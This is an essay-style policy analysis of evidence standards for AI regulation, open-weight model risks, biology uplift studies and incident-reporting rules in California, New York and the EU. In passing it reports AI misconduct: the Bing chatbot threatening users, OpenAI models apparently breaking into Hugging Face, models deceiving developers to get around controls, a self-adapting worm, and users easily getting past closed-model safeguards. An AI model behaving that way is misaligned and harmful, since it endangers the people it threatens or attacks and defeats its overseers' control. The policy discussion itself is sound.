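The industry letter of July 2026 called for protections tied to harms that had already occurred. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote several earlier versions of this view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understood the marginal risks of AI. A group of seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, who had also worked on the marginal risk framework, wanted a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy."

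This caution is reasonable because a government that acts on a wrong prediction gives up real benefits to prevent a harm that may never come, and the rule may be hard to repeal. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the problem an evidence dilemma, since acting early can entrench ineffective policies and acting late can leave people exposed to serious risks.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. Past success can be misleading too, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They also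 complain that five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's paper had not disclosed their ties to companies. As with the charge of regulatory capture, a selfish motive for demanding more evidence doesn't show that the existing evidence is sufficient.

Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

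A ban on publishing weights is a substantive rule, while a duty to test a model and report the results is a process rule. Mandatory pre-release testing becomes substantive once the government can block a model that fails. On this view, a government could require the tests now but wait for evidence about a particular model before blocking it.

Casper and colleagues' warning about delayed government action, which wasn't specific to open weights, is more serious when nobody can reverse a release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model causes 20 serious attacks a month and that a government requires one month of demonstrated harm before acting. If the model is closed, the developer withdraws it and the total is about 20. If the weights are public and defences take a year to catch up, the total is 240. Delaying a release by mistake usually does less harm, because the developer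 can still publish the weights later.

A startup that delays a release may fail while it waits, and the delay achieves little if someone else publishes a similar model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. One careful developer can't do much about this, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all developers.

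Özcan and colleagues warn that an absence of catastrophe is not evidence of safety, but this applies better to some harms than to others. If extortion by hackers didn't increase for two years after the release of a capable open model, that would be some evidence that the model had added little. An attack that could kill thousands would probably be rare and take a long time to prepare. A first year without one would be likely even if the model had made such an attack much easier, so it would be very weak evidence of safety.

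In 2024, eight members of Congress said the dangers behind SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, were hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the critics had been wrong and that he believed the bill would have covered the incident. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret opposing the bill. The attack makes it hard to dismiss escaped models as science fiction, but it supports Wiener's case for auditing closed laboratories much more than any case for restricting open weights.

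### Tests where there is no incident

Biology is the clearest case where waiting for an incident would be unwise. No AI model is known to have given important help in a biological attack, and the first such attack could be a catastrophe. Tests are the main alternative source of evidence, and two studies from February 2026 gave very different impressions.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use leading language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out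 of the models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five without it.

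That result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The estimate for the AI group's success rate ranged from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this too was uncertain. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

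The two studies are compatible, because a model can explain what to do but a novice still has to learn to handle cells and equipment. A high score on a written test therefore overstates what a person could do with the model, and it would be a mistake to base a release decision on written tests alone. But both studies used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since, so neither result reliably indicates the risk from weights released at the end of 2026.

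All the leading models in these studies were closed. Hong and colleagues used versions without the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests, so their participants were closer to the position of someone running an open-weight model. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If this was typical, the safeguards on closed models in 2025 did little to stop people, and publishing an equally capable model would have added less risk than it seemed. Stronger safeguards on closed models since then would increase the difference in risk between open and closed models.

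Tests for an open-weight release have to account for how users can modify the model afterwards, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. According to Özcan and colleagues, the company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. No outside body oversaw that decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that open-weight models need testing under malicious fine-tuning, but that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A criminal may find a better method than the testers did, and may have years to look for it.

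Tests also need to check whether removing dangerous material from the training data has worked. Several studies cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that this filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, but one found it ineffective for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues note that even when filtering works, a user can give the model the missing information in a document or let it search the web.

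*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for biological work by AI agents, suggests limiting some abilities more than others. Developers would restrict help with evading DNA order checks for all users, but vary access by user for help with designing DNA fragments or programming laboratory robots. Only a developer that keeps its model's weights closed can vary access in this way.

Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how capable the model is. A model that exceeded the best closed models would get the most intensive checks, including an outside audit, and one far behind them would get a simpler evaluation. They also recommend releasing models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely as a service, and published the weights only after its evaluations. This gave defenders some time, though uncensored copies have since appeared.

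Laboratory demonstrations can add evidence about hacking too. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto work from June 2026 showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. This work answers the second of the six questions better than many real attacks do, even though it isn't an incident, because no company could have shut off the model. Like the biology tests, it doesn't show whether anyone will use such a tool to cause harm.

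### What developers have to report

Better reporting would fill some of the gaps in the table, but current rules mostly cover developers of the largest models and harm that has already happened.

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that other laws apply to some cases. For example, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A House bill introduced in June would make developers of leading models report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

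In October the White House's new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing, and set up channels for reporting near misses as well. The guidance focuses on models that cross limits set by their operators. A criminal who tells an open model to attack a hospital is its operator and hasn't lost control of it, so the attack would fall outside that focus.

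California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a mass-casualty attack
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
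- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) called it unclear in July whether the Hugging Face attack qualified. In August a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported. The best-documented AI attack of the year therefore became public because the victim and then OpenAI chose to disclose it.

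The reporting section of SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, does not distinguish between open and closed models. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer of an open-weight model may never discover an incident if it can't see what users do, and so would have nothing to report. Members of the public can also submit reports, which could help if a victim knows which model the attacker used. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but California will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

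New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same definition of an incident and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that the act also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and keeps the reports from the public. A threshold based on computing power excludes smaller models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in LameHug and the image generators that offenders run at home. Matias and Zhang argue that it also doesn't account for models becoming more efficient or for what an AI agent can do with its tools.

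The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The definition doesn't cover near misses. Article 73 sets a reporting deadline of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but not general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to report serious incidents whether or not they publish the weights.

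That puts some open-weight models within the European rules, but it doesn't help their developers find out about misuse. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice allows for this difficulty by putting more weight on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. Many other countries have no reporting duty of any kind; *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found eight.

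GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting regimes cover near misses, require independent investigations of serious incidents, and make it easier to establish which AI agent was responsible. For open models, Matias and Zhang's proposal to collect reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy a model is probably more important. Hosting services and cloud companies would have to report the misuse they found, but the rule would still miss misuse by people who run a model on their own machines, unless their victims find enough evidence to identify the model.
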